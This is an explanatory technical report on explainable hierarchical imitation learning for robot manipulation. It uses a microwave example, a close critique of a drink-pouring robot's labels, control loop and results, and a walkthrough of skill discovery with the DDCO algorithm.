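# Explainable hierarchical imitation learning for robot manipulation

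## What a hierarchical robot policy is and what can be inspected in it

Hierarchical imitation learning teaches a robot a task that has several steps. People perform the task, usually by steering the robot, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a set of smaller controllers and a rule that chooses among them. A policy is the function that takes what the robot senses and returns what it does next, and the controllers and the rule together form a layered policy. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) uses the term "hierarchical imitation learning" for learning such a policy from expert demonstrations. A person can inspect each part of a layered policy separately.

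The running example is a robot arm that has to warm a slice of bread in a microwave. It must open the door, pick up the bread, put it inside, close the door, and press start.

### One network from image to movement

A demonstration of this task is a recording. For manipulation, according to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), it can contain camera images, the state of the robot and the commands that it received. Write o for an observation and a for an action. The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy π(a | o) by supervised learning to output the demonstrator's action for each observation. Training adjusts the policy until the recorded actions are as probable as possible, which means minimising

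−Σ log π(a | o)

over all the recorded pairs. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around one predicted action, this comes down to shrinking the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action, as Krishnan, Fox and colleagues (2017), in *DDCO*, show.

Imitation learning can pick up skills that nobody knows how to write down. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. It also warns that low error on the recorded demonstrations does not guarantee success on the robot. Each action changes what the camera sees next, so a small mistake can lead the arm into scenes that no demonstration covers.

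If the gripper closes on air beside the bread, the developer has the image, the wrong movement and a very large set of numbers in between, none of them labelled with a step such as "opening the door". *RE4* (2026), which proposes a simpler imitation method based on retrieval, describes the most expressive current policies as "effectively" black boxes and cites an argument that many of them largely memorise their demonstrations and replay the nearest one. A developer who watches only the movements of a successful run would have trouble telling replay from skill. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that this opacity also hides whether the robot is working in conditions that its training data covered densely enough to rely on.

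A policy can also fit the demonstrations for the wrong reason. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example from driving. A brake light comes on because the driver brakes, but a model that treats the light as the cause of braking can still reach a low training error. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace this problem to behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions without using any information about what caused them. They found the problem in several benchmark control tasks and in realistic driving settings, and found that it could make a policy perform worse when given more information.

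### Two levels and a rule for ending a step

A hierarchical policy puts a choice of step between the image and the movement. Let h stand for a step, such as "pick up the bread". The upper level, the selector p(h | o), gives each step a probability for the current observation. The lower level holds a sub-policy p(a | o, h) for each step, and the sub-policy outputs the movements. If the selector chose afresh at every moment, the whole policy would be

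p(a | o) = Σ p(h | o) · p(a | o, h)

with the sum running over the five steps of the microwave task.

Choosing afresh at every moment would cause trouble at the microwave door, though. Picture the gripper on the handle of a half-open door that hides the inside of the oven. The camera records that image both while the robot is opening the door and while it is closing it, and the correct movements are opposite. Only the step already under way tells the two situations apart. The policy therefore needs a third component, a rule for ending a step: β(o), the probability that the current step stops at observation o. Each step has its own β. With probability 1 − β the robot carries on with the step it was in, and with probability β the selector picks again:

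p(next h | current h, o) = (1 − β(o)) · [next h = current h] + β(o) · p(next h | o)

where the square bracket is 1 if the step stays the same and 0 otherwise. Say the robot is putting the bread inside, the image shows the bread on the plate and the gripper open, β is 0.9, and the selector gives "close the door" a probability of 0.95. The chance that the robot now goes on to close the door is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

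This construction comes from the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, developed for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. An option is a course of action that lasts for some time, and it has three parts:

- a policy, which selects the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state;
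- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option at all.

Their example is an option called open-the-door. Its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. Another policy, which this report calls the selector, chooses among the available options.

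Krishnan and colleagues adapted the framework to robots that learn from demonstrations. Their options have only a policy and a termination condition, and the lack of an initiation set makes them harder to inspect. A person can read a condition such as "start this only if a door is present" and check it in advance, whereas a learned selector only tends to give the step a low probability when there is no door.

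Researchers now use the two-level design with much larger models. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an upper model reads the overall task and the camera image and outputs an intermediate command. The lower model is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and an instruction, here the intermediate command, into robot actions.

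*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) notes that the hierarchical approach originally aimed at better performance and generalisation on tasks that break into parts. Krishnan and colleagues argue for it on the same grounds. On a surgical robot that had to insert a needle, their hierarchical policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and the next best imitation method in 6 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to establish a difference. They have stronger evidence that the hierarchy needs less data. In a simulated pushing task, it reached the maximum reward with 30 demonstrations, while a comparable single network needed 60. Any readability the hierarchy offers is a by-product that the training objective does nothing to preserve.

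### Four objects of inspection

To understand one run of the microwave robot, a person can inspect the boundaries between steps, the current step label, the rule that selects the step, and the internal workings of a sub-policy.

**The boundaries** show the developer where in the run to look. If the bread ends up on the floor and the log shows that "put the bread inside" lasted two seconds instead of the usual eight, the developer knows which stretch of video to watch. The log does not record whether a step ended because it succeeded. Sutton and colleagues allow a termination condition to fire when the arm reaches its target or when an unexpected event takes it outside the region the controller was meant for. In one of Chen and colleagues' systems, the boundary carries even less information, because the robot consults the upper model after every five control steps, whatever has happened.

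Demonstrations record observations and actions but not where each step begins and ends, so either a person marks the steps or an algorithm infers them. Zhang and Paschalidis prove that one such algorithm gets close to the true parameters with high probability, provided that the expert's behaviour has the form of a policy over options and that further technical conditions hold. It is an empirical question whether a person putting bread into a microwave behaves this way.

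**The current step label** would show an operator what the robot is supposed to be doing now. An operator who reads "close the door" while the bread is still on the counter can stop the arm. But the label may not affect the movement. The sub-policy p(a | o, h) receives both the image and the label h, and it can ignore h. If the image alone is enough to predict the demonstrator's next action, training does little to make the network use the label. The screen could then show a sensible sequence of steps that has no effect on the arm. Testing for this requires changing the label while holding the image fixed and watching the action, as a later section discusses. There may also be moments with no label to display. Krishnan and colleagues let their upper level bypass the options and issue a movement command directly, which it did more often when the algorithm had too few options to cover the task.

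A developer can use **the selector** to find out what the robot would have done if, for example, the door had been shut, by feeding it an image with the door shut and reading the probabilities it outputs. In the simplest experiment of Krishnan and colleagues, the selector is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of quantities such as joint angles and the position of a box into probabilities, so a person could read the rule weight by weight. When the selector is a neural network over camera images, a person can still read the probabilities but not the reasons for them.

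Even with a fully readable selector, a developer cannot tell whether any of its steps suits the scene, because its probabilities must add up to one over the steps it knows. If a toaster replaces the microwave, the selector will still divide its probability among opening the door, picking up the bread and the other steps, and it may give one of them a high value. The brake-light problem also occurs at this level. If the lamp inside the oven went on whenever a demonstrator opened the door, the selector may have learned to wait for the lamp. A readable rule would expose that cue, but a developer would still have to judge whether the cue will be reliable in a kitchen with a broken bulb.

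**A sub-policy** generates the robot's movements. A developer can shift the bread five centimetres in the image and see whether the predicted grasp shifts with it. If the grasp goes to where the bread lay in the demonstrations instead, that would be a sign of the replay that *RE4* describes. Such tests don't explain why the robot was picking up bread at that moment, because the selector decides when to call each sub-policy, and a sub-policy can work perfectly even when it is called at the wrong time.

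Sutton and colleagues wrote that options are "no longer black boxes" because they are policies that one can examine and change, unlike the extended actions in an older theory, which were treated as indivisible units. However, being able to examine a policy does not guarantee understanding it. A hierarchy divides the robot's policy into smaller, named sub-policies, but a sub-policy that is a deep network trained by behaviour cloning is opaque for the same reasons as a single network trained on the whole task.

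### Built-in, after-the-fact, plausible, faithful

The step label and the selector are part of the system that controls the robot. Saulières calls an explanation intrinsic when a person can interpret the policy by its design, and post-hoc when someone produces it after training for a policy that was not made to be readable. A common post-hoc method is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the opaque one and then show people the simpler model. In the survey, hierarchical policies are the largest group among those that are "inherently understandable", with 20 of 54 works, though only 12 of the 20 concentrate on interpretability. Saulières defines a policy as inherently understandable if a person can explain each decision by looking at the policy itself, which might be a set of rules or an equation. Many robot policies only partly meet this definition. For example, a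 policy with a readable selector on top of five neural networks meets it only for the choice of step.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a second distinction, independent of the first, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their standard example of plausibility alone is a separate text generator trained to imitate human-written explanations. They wrote about language-processing models, but the terms also apply to robot policies.

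Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that built-in explanations are faithful. They argue that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that someone has to verify, by the same tests as for any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, a component inside many language models that weights parts of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning. Similarly, a step label in a robot policy would be a built-in but unfaithful explanation if the sub-policy ignored it.

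The distinction between built-in and after-the-fact explanations can blur. One of the upper models of Chen and colleagues writes out reasoning before each command, so at run time the reasoning appears to be part of the decision. The team created the training examples by having another model, Gemini, look at the first frame of each step in existing recordings and explain why that step was needed. The upper model therefore learned to imitate Gemini's explanations, which do not record what the demonstrator was thinking. The text may still influence the command that follows it, but how sensible it sounds does not show whether it does.

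People also cannot establish whether explanations are faithful by reading and rating them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could judge faithfulness by reading an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Since any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere, they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. For example, the microwave robot's label might control the arm while it moves freely between counter and oven, but have almost no effect once the fingers touch the bread. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can only measure it through indirect tests, whose results may differ between tasks and models.

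### Who needs the explanation

The developer who debugs the robot needs faithfulness most directly. If the arm closes the door on the bread, a step may have ended too early, the selector may have made a wrong choice, or a sub-policy may have placed the bread badly. Each of these faults needs a different repair. If the displayed step did not affect the movement, the developer will collect new demonstrations for the wrong part of the policy.

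An operator standing beside the arm has only seconds to understand an explanation, and mostly wants to know what the robot will do next. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machinery with partly or fully self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly "where relevant", for example "what it is going to do and why". A step label tells the operator what the robot will do, but the operator depends on the selector to learn why.

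An operator may benefit even from an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting would not reflect the model's reasoning.

The person who must approve the robot before it goes into a kitchen or a factory cannot accept that, because they have to vouch for runs that have not happened yet. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. An approver would like something to check beforehand, and *Explainable Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Robotic Drink Pouring* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers users a graph of the robot's steps for that purpose. The Machinery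 Regulation helps mainly after the event. It requires that autonomous machinery can record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and that the data remain available for one year so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity if a national authority asks. A log of step labels would fall under this only where the labels belong to a safety function. The stricter duties of the EU's AI Act no longer apply directly. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a Social Europe opinion piece critical of the change, reports that lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime in 2026 and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules.

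## A complete example: a robot that pours drinks

Explainable hierarchical imitation learning takes its name from the drink-pouring system of Zhang and colleagues. A robot arm tilts a source container over a cup or bowl, has to fill the cup or bowl to at least 90 per cent without spilling, and then tilts the container back. A colour camera records the scene. The system is simple enough to follow from the recordings to the command sent to the arm. The team published the control loop line by line, so a reader can also work out how much the labels on the screen influence the pouring.

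### Recordings, phases and fill states

A person steered the arm through 80 pours in 20 scenes, each with its own combination of container and drink, and the system recorded them at 25 Hz, or 25 times a second. People then labelled the images by hand. One set of labels divides each pour into four phases:

- approaching: the arm is tilting the source container but no drink has come out;
- pouring: the arm keeps tilting and drink flows into the target container;
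- slowing down: the target container is nearly full and the arm starts to tilt back;
- leaving: the target container is full and the arm returns to its original pose.

The other set records how full the target container is. If the container holds V millilitres and the team chooses N fill states, each state covers k = V/N millilitres. State 0 is the empty container and belongs to the approaching phase. States 1 to N − 1 belong to pouring, state N to slowing down, and state N + 1 to leaving. For a household robot and a 100 ml container, Zhang and colleagues suggest states of 20 ml, which gives N = 5 and an error of about 10 ml. A laboratory robot with an allowed error of only 5 ml would need N = 10. Finer states allow more accurate pouring, but the networks may need more demonstrations.

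People chose the labels before training, so nobody has to guess what "slowing down" means. But labelling takes hours, and the method only suits tasks whose steps someone can define clearly. Zhang and colleagues think opening a door is one such task. Its phases would be approaching the door, grasping the handle, opening the door and leaving the handle, with one state for every 10 degrees of opening.

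### Three networks and a threshold

The system has three neural networks, each of which receives the camera image. F1 outputs a probability for each phase, and F2 outputs a probability for each fill state. F3 outputs an angular velocity, the speed at which the arm should tilt the source container. The team trained F1 and F2 as classifiers on the human labels, and trained F3 by behaviour cloning on the demonstrators' speeds.

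F2 starts its training from the parameters of F1. F3 reuses the image-processing layers of F2 unchanged and learns only the layers on top of them. F2 and F3 therefore compute the fill state and the speed from the same features, which are numbers extracted from the image.

On images held back from training, F1 identified the phase correctly 98.14 per cent of the time, and F2 identified the fill state correctly 91.09 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the fill-state errors come from the human labels, because the exact boundary between states is hard to judge. The test images came from the same 20 scenes as the training images, so these figures don't show how well the networks would work on a new cup.

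If the screen showed the most probable label for every image, it would flicker. The system therefore changes a label only when the new one has a clear lead. Let c be the current phase, and let c′ be the most probable phase among c and the phases after it. The system computes

ΔP = P(c′) − P(c)

and switches to c′ if ΔP is at least λ, a threshold that the team sets by hand. Otherwise it keeps c. The same rule applies to the fill states. In the terms of the previous section, F1, F2 and this rule together form the selector, and the threshold does the job of the termination probability β. The formula only allows labels to move forwards, on the grounds that liquid does not flow back into the source container.

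An invented example shows how much the threshold λ matters. Suppose the current fill state is 4, and for the next images F2 gives states 4, 5 and 6 probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. State 5 leads state 4 by 0.25, so the label changes to 5 with λ = 0.2 but stays at 4 with λ = 0.3. A moment later the probabilities are 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55. With λ = 0.3 the label jumps from 4 to 6, and state 5 never appears on the screen, even though it had the highest probability for a while.

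Something similar happened when the team tuned λ. In Scene 14, the fill state fluctuated between 2 and 3 when λ was 0.2 or lower, which the forward-only formula should have prevented, and the system skipped state 5 when λ was above 0.3. The team chose 0.3 for that scene and 0.2 for Scene 15. A sequence of states may therefore look orderly to a user partly because someone picked the threshold after looking at the probabilities for that scene.

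The system presents the result as a **logical graph**, a diagram with states as nodes and transitions as arrows. In a normal pour into an empty container, the graph runs from state 0 through states 1 to N and ends at N + 1, with the phase written beside each state. Zhang and colleagues intend the graph to be the part of the system that users see. They expect it to increase users' trust and help people trace the cause of a failure.

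### What the labels control

While the robot is pouring, the control loop repeats the following steps for each new image:

1. F1 and the threshold rule determine the phase.
2. In the approaching phase the arm tilts at one fixed speed, and in the leaving phase it returns at another. The team estimated both speeds from the demonstrations.
3. In the pouring and slowing-down phases, F2 and the threshold rule determine the fill state s, and F3 proposes a speed. The controller then clips this speed to the range that the demonstrators used in state s. Once s has reached a goal state set by the user, the controller uses the range of state N instead.
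4. The controller works out the new tilt angle from the speed and clips it to the range of angles that the demonstrators used in the current phase.

If F3 proposes the speed ω′, and the demonstrated speeds in state s ran from a minimum to a maximum, step 3 comes down to

ω = min(max(ω′, minimum for s), maximum for s)

In the approaching and leaving phases, the phase label fully determines the speed, so the image affects the speed only through the label. If someone changed the label from "approaching" to "leaving", the arm would start to tilt back. The label is therefore a faithful explanation by construction in these two phases, but the least can go wrong in them because no drink is flowing.

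The label has much less influence in the pouring and slowing-down phases. Unlike the sub-policy p(a | o, h) of the previous section, F3 receives only image features, not the phase or the fill state. The controller uses the fill state only afterwards, when it clips the speed or compares the state with the goal.

The phase label only changes the permitted tilt angles. Step 3 treats pouring and slowing down the same way, so the arm does not slow down just because the screen changes from "pouring" to "slowing down". It slows down if F3 proposes a lower speed or if the limits of the current fill state require one. Suppose the demonstrators had kept the container between 50 and 95 degrees while pouring and between 60 and 85 degrees while slowing down (invented numbers). At a tilt of 70 degrees, this change of label would have no effect. At 90 degrees, the controller would immediately command a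 tilt of 85 degrees.

The next table shows the effect of the fill state for a container with N = 8. All the numbers are invented, and negative speeds mean tilting back.

| Fill state on the screen | Range of demonstrated speeds (degrees per second) | Command if F3 proposes 4 | Command if F3 proposes 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | −6 to −2 | −2 | −2 |

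When F3 proposes 4 degrees per second, the arm moves the same way whether the screen shows state 3 or state 4. When F3 proposes 5.5, the two states produce slightly different movements. State 8 reverses the arm whatever F3 proposes. The label's effect on the movement therefore depends on how wide the ranges are and how much they overlap, and the logical graph doesn't show users either of these.

The label and the movement will usually still match, because F2 and F3 use the same features. If a pale drink produces features typical of a full cup, F2 may report a fill state that is too high while F3 proposes a speed suited to a full cup. A user who saw both errors might conclude that one had caused the other. To find out, one would have to change the label while keeping the image fixed and check whether the movement changed.

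The fill state has its clearest effect when a user asks for a smaller drink. In Scene 28 the robot normally poured 150 ml. To make it pour 90 ml, Zhang and colleagues changed the graph so that the robot jumped from state 4, at 70 ml, straight to state 8. The image still shows a half-full container, and F3 learned from pours that filled the container, so it will probably output a motion that keeps pouring, but the limits of state 8 override that output. A user can therefore change the robot's behaviour by editing a readable graph, without new demonstrations. For an ordinary pour to the top, where the goal is state N, the comparison with the goal changes nothing, because the controller would use the limits of state N anyway.

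It is unclear from the published loop how the robot gets from "slowing down" to "leaving" when the container is only 60 per cent full. The phase always comes from F1, which learned "leaving" from images of full containers, and no line moves the phase forward once the robot has reached the goal.

In a later system, the step information does reach the action network. *One-Shot Domain-Adaptive Imitation Learning via Progressive Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that poured lentils, rice and couscous. One network estimates the stage of tilting and the direction of movement from the image. A second network receives the probabilities of these stages and directions instead of the image, so changing the probabilities would directly change the movement. When the team gave the second network only the most probable class, its error on test data rose from 0.0023 to 0.0037.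 A screen that displays only the most probable stage would therefore leave out information that the second network uses.

### How well the robot poured

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with ordinary behaviour cloning in eight scenes. Four (Scenes 17 to 20) were in the training data, and four (21 to 24) were new. They tested each method 100 times, with 10 to 15 attempts in each scene. An attempt counted as a success if the robot spilled nothing and filled at least 90 per cent of the container.

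| Scenes | Behaviour cloning | Hierarchical system |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 35 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| New | 24 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| All | 59 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

A difference of 33 successes in 100 attempts is too large to be due to chance. The advantage was greater in the new scenes, where behaviour cloning failed more than half the time. But there were only four new scenes: green tea in a small pink bowl, black coffee in a big blue cylinder, green tea in a white cone and orange juice in a small green bowl. All attempts in a scene used the same container and drink, so the evidence that the system generalises comes from only four combinations.

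It is much less clear that the hierarchy produced the improvement. The hierarchical system differed from its rival in several other ways:

- it learned from phase and fill-state labels that people had added by hand;
- it moved at fixed speeds in two of the four phases;
- the controller clipped its speeds and angles to the demonstrated ranges;
- its action network predicted a speed, whereas the behaviour-cloning network predicted the angle of the container.

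Any of these could account for part of the gap. The limits are a strong candidate, because they may prevent spills if the network occasionally outputs a wild movement. Zhang and colleagues write that the threshold rule and the limits help compensate for errors in the estimated fill state.

A fairer test would give behaviour cloning the same kind of limits. A second test would train a single network to predict phases and fill states alongside the speed, and ignore those predictions while the robot pours. If that network also succeeded about 92 times in 100, the benefit would come from the extra labels during training rather than from the hierarchy at run time.

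A more recent paper, *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), makes such a comparison. In it, a language model directs a pouring robot, and a task graph fixes the order of the steps. One baseline removes only the task graph's ordering and keeps the same language model, safety checks, retries and motion planner, so any difference in results can be attributed to the ordering. The paper treats small differences with caution, though, because each task had ten trials.

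The 2022 follow-up also leaves the question open. Zhang and colleagues report 31 successes in 40 attempts with their new system, against 14 in 40 for behaviour cloning. They attribute the improvement to temporal information, because their action network receives features from a sequence of recent images while the baseline handles each image separately. If they are right, a single network with memory might have improved as much.

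The 2021 team also tested the robot in situations that no demonstration contained. In four cases the target container already held some drink, so the robot started from a later fill state. It succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts. In four other cases someone added drink or ice cubes while the robot was pouring, and the success rate fell to between 60 and 80 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions requires more adaptive methods. They did not test behaviour cloning in these situations, so it is unclear how much of the adaptability comes from the fill states. F3's input also shows how full the container is, so F3 might adjust the speed without any label.

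The results for smaller drinks are as follows:

| Requested amount | Share of the normal amount | Success rate | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ml instead of 130 ml | 54% | 0.60 | Scene 32 |
| 90 ml instead of 150 ml | 60% | 0.50 | Scene 28 |
| 90 ml instead of 150 ml | 60% | 0.80 | Scene 34 |
| 110 ml instead of 130 ml | 85% | 0.90 | Scene 32 |
| 130 ml instead of 150 ml | 87% | 0.90 | Scene 34 |

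These five rates average 0.74, but Zhang and colleagues give an overall rate of 0.84. They mention ten scenes with ten trials, while their table has five settings in three scenes. Five more settings with equally many trials would have to average 0.94 to bring the overall rate to 0.84. In both scenes with two targets, the robot did better when the target was closer to the normal amount. The gap in the control loop could explain this, since a nearly full container looks more like the ones from which F1 learned to recognise the end of a pour, but there are too few results to confirm it.

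A single success rate also doesn't show how close the robot came to the requested amount. *FlowVLA* (2026), a study of pouring to a set weight, reports separately whether the robot completed the movement and whether the final mass was within 10 per cent of the target. Separate figures for Scene 28 would show whether the robot spilled the drink in half of its attempts or just poured too much.

### Predicting failure from the labels

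Zhang and colleagues present two of their experiments as ways to increase users' trust. The experiments can show whether the labels deserve trust, but because no users took part, they can't show whether people would trust the robot more, or trust it at the right moments. A later section covers studies with users.

In the first of the two, they tried to predict failures before letting the robot pour by itself. A person steers the robot through the new task once. F1 and F2 then label the recorded images, and the user compares the resulting logical graph with the one that the task should produce. The team predicts a failure if any of the following happens:

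- the label from the network falls behind the phase or fill state that a person has assigned to the previous image;
- the phases do not follow one another in the order approaching, pouring, slowing down, leaving;
- the fill state jumps by more than 3 from one image to the next before reaching state N, because so much liquid cannot arrive in a fraction of a second.

They tested this in ten scenes, five from the training data and five new. They deliberately disturbed two of them, putting milk in the target container in Scene 17 and moving the camera slightly in Scene 29. The method predicted failure in only these two scenes, and the robot failed in both. It predicted success in the other eight, and the robot succeeded in all but Scene 20, so nine of the ten predictions were right.

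Always predicting success would have been right in seven of the ten scenes. The logical graph predicted nine correctly. It caught two of the three failures, both in scenes that the team had disturbed, and missed one in a scene from the training data. A person who knew about the milk and the camera might have flagged both disturbed scenes without a graph.

One possible reason for the miss is that the method never tests F3. A person does the pouring in the recording, so the images show a pour that goes well, and F1 and F2 can label all of them correctly even if F3 would propose a bad speed. Once the robot pours by itself, its small errors lead to images that the recording does not contain. Scene 20 may also have been bad luck, since a robot that succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts in familiar scenes still fails occasionally, and one outcome per scene is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

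The rule about jumps, if applied literally, can also predict failure when the robot succeeds. In one test with part-filled containers, again in Scene 17, the robot went straight from state 0 to state 5, which breaks the rule, but it succeeded in every attempt. The rules describe a pour into an empty container, and a user has to adapt them for any other kind of pour.

The procedure also takes a lot of work for a single prediction. Someone has to steer the robot through the new task, and the first rule requires a person to label the recording. By then the user has a new labelled demonstration, which Zhang and colleagues recommend using to retrain the networks if the prediction is bad.

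More recent methods monitor the robot while it works and need no human labels for the steps. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, which learns without any examples of failure and predicts one only when two separate modules both give a warning. This design addresses a problem similar to the false alarm in Scene 17, because a detector that reacts to everything unfamiliar will also react to situations the robot can handle. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) computes a score from the latest images and actions and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. Since these actions come from the robot's own policy, such a detector can catch a bad movement that the check on a human-steered recording would miss. But it outputs only "abnormal" or "nominal",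 so an operator would have a reason to stop the robot but, unlike with the logical graph, no indication of which step went wrong.

### Heat maps and a failed latte

In the other experiment on trust, the team disturbed the robot while it poured and examined which parts of the image had determined the labels. They used Grad-CAM, a common method for image classifiers. It measures how strongly a label's score depends on each region in the network's last convolutional layer, which preserves the rough layout of the image, and colours the most influential regions red.

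In one test, someone added milk and sugar and stirred the coffee with a stick, and in another, a hand suddenly appeared near the target container. F1 identified every phase correctly in both tests, but F2 got some of the fill states wrong. Zhang and colleagues blame the coffee's changed colour for the errors in the first test and suspect that a change in lighting caused those in the second. The robot still completed both pours. The red regions appeared to follow the shape of the container and the surface of the liquid, and the team concluded that users could trust the robot's decisions despite the disturbances.

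The heat maps suggest that the networks used the relevant part of the image and largely ignored the stick and the hand. They don't show that the networks interpreted that part correctly, and in both tests some fill states were wrong even though the highlighted region looked sensible. The team shows maps only for F1 and F2, which produce the labels, so the maps don't explain the speed, which comes from F3.

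The robot's success with wrong fill states is to be expected from the control loop, because the error has no effect on the arm as long as the speed proposed by F3 lies within the limits of both the right and the wrong state. The team describes this as robustness, which is accurate as far as pouring is concerned. But it also means that the fill state on the screen had little to do with how the robot poured, which is a problem for anyone relying on it to understand the movement.

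The labels were more useful when a large milk container blocked the camera's view. F1 output "approaching" when the robot should have been slowing down, and F2 output state 8. These labels contradict each other because only state 0 belongs to the approaching phase. The team's rules predicted a failure, and the heat map showed that the milk container was the obstacle. A user could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about neural networks.

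For their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the logical graph to trace a failure. They compared Scene 9, which was in the training data, with Scene 10, which had changed lighting, and Scene 32, which had a latte in a blue cone that the networks had not been trained on. In Scene 9, the correct states had high probabilities and followed one another as expected. In Scene 10, some transitions were wrong, but the robot still succeeded. In Scene 32, the system skipped many states and the robot failed. The team concluded that the skipped states had caused the failure, and suggested that the lighting and the latte's properties might have caused the skipping.

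The graph helps by directing a developer to the fill states, and within them to the moments when F2 gave the correct state a low probability. But wrong states did no harm in Scene 10 or in the tests with the stick and the hand, so the graph alone does not show that they did harm in Scene 32.

The control loop could have failed in two ways. The label may have jumped to state N too early, so that the state's limits made the robot tilt the source container back before the cone was full. Or the latte may have produced misleading features, causing F2 to compute the wrong states and F3, independently, to compute the wrong speeds. Both failures would produce the same graph. A developer could tell which happened by repeating the pour with the correct fill states entered by hand. If the robot then succeeded, the developer should retrain F2 or adjust the threshold. If it failed again, correcting the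 labels would not be enough, and F3 would need new demonstrations with latte.

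## Dividing demonstrations into steps and naming the skills

Many robot demonstrations lack the hand-made labels that the pouring robot learned from, so a developer who wants a hierarchy must first decide where "pick up the bread" ends and "put the bread inside" begins. People or a vision-language model (which takes in images and text and writes text) can mark these boundaries, or an algorithm can look for them in the unlabelled recordings. Each method has different drawbacks and introduces different kinds of error into the explanation that an operator reads.

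### People, models and discovery

Labelling by hand gives every step an agreed meaning, as in the pouring system, but it takes the most time. The team also needs rules for awkward cases, such as a gripper that touches the bread, lets go and tries again. The remaining errors come from judgement. For example, two annotators may place the same boundary half a second apart. Annotators also see only the video. If a demonstrator paused at the oven door to check that the plate was straight, the annotator will probably label the pause "open the door" because no permitted label fits better.

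A vision-language model can label thousands of recordings, leaving people only a sample to check. But if the model sees one frame per second, it can't place step boundaries more precisely than that. If it also reads the instruction "warm the bread", it may list the usual steps for that task, including opening a door that was already open. It may write "grasp the toast" for one recording and "pick up the bread" for the next, so the same step counts as two different ones. A model also tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same situation occurs, so more data won't average it out. The selector then learns to reproduce the mistake in fluent language, which makes it hard for an operator to notice.

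Discovering skills from unlabelled recordings requires no annotator, but the developer still has to choose how many skills the algorithm may use, train it several times and then work out what each skill is. The algorithm tries to divide the demonstrations in a way that helps predict the demonstrator's actions, so a person may not recognise the resulting pieces as steps. The algorithm only numbers the skills, so any name shown on the screen is someone's interpretation.

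### Inferring the hidden step

The algorithm of Krishnan and colleagues, Discovery of Deep Continuous Options (DDCO), treats the step as a hidden variable h_t, alongside the recorded observation o_t and action a_t of each frame t. The algorithm assumes that a two-level policy produced the actions. The probability of the recorded actions together with one particular sequence of steps is then

p(h₁ | o₁) · p(a₁ | o₁, h₁) · Π p(h_t | h_{t−1}, o_t) · p(a_t | o_t, h_t)

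where the product runs over all frames after the first. The term p(h_t | h_{t−1}, o_t) combines the termination probability β and the selector as in the first section. The full expression also contains the probabilities with which the scene changes after each action, but these don't depend on the policy, so training can ignore them.

Since nobody knows the true sequence of steps, the likelihood of a recording is the sum of this expression over all possible sequences. The needle-insertion task of Krishnan and colleagues has 15 time steps and five skills, which makes 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, sequences for each recording. The algorithm avoids listing them by going through the recording once from the beginning and once from the end and adding up probabilities on the way. It then alternates between two operations:

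1. **Inferring the steps.** With the networks held fixed, the algorithm computes three probabilities for every frame and skill, given the whole recording: u_t(h), that skill h is under way; v_t(h), that the selector has just chosen it; and w_t(h), that it is under way and will continue into the next frame.
2. **Updating the networks.** The algorithm changes the parameters a little in the direction that makes the recording more probable. If ∇ stands for that direction, each frame and skill contributes

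u_t(h) · ∇ log p(a_t | o_t, h) + v_t(h) · ∇ log p(h | o_t) + [u_t(h) − w_t(h)] · ∇ log β_h(o_{t+1}) + w_t(h) · ∇ log (1 − β_h(o_{t+1}))

The first term is weighted behaviour cloning, in which each frame trains a sub-policy in proportion to the algorithm's estimated probability that the sub-policy's skill was under way. The second term trains the selector on the frames where a skill probably began. The last two terms, which don't apply to the final frame, train the termination rule to stop where the skill probably stopped and to continue where it probably continued.

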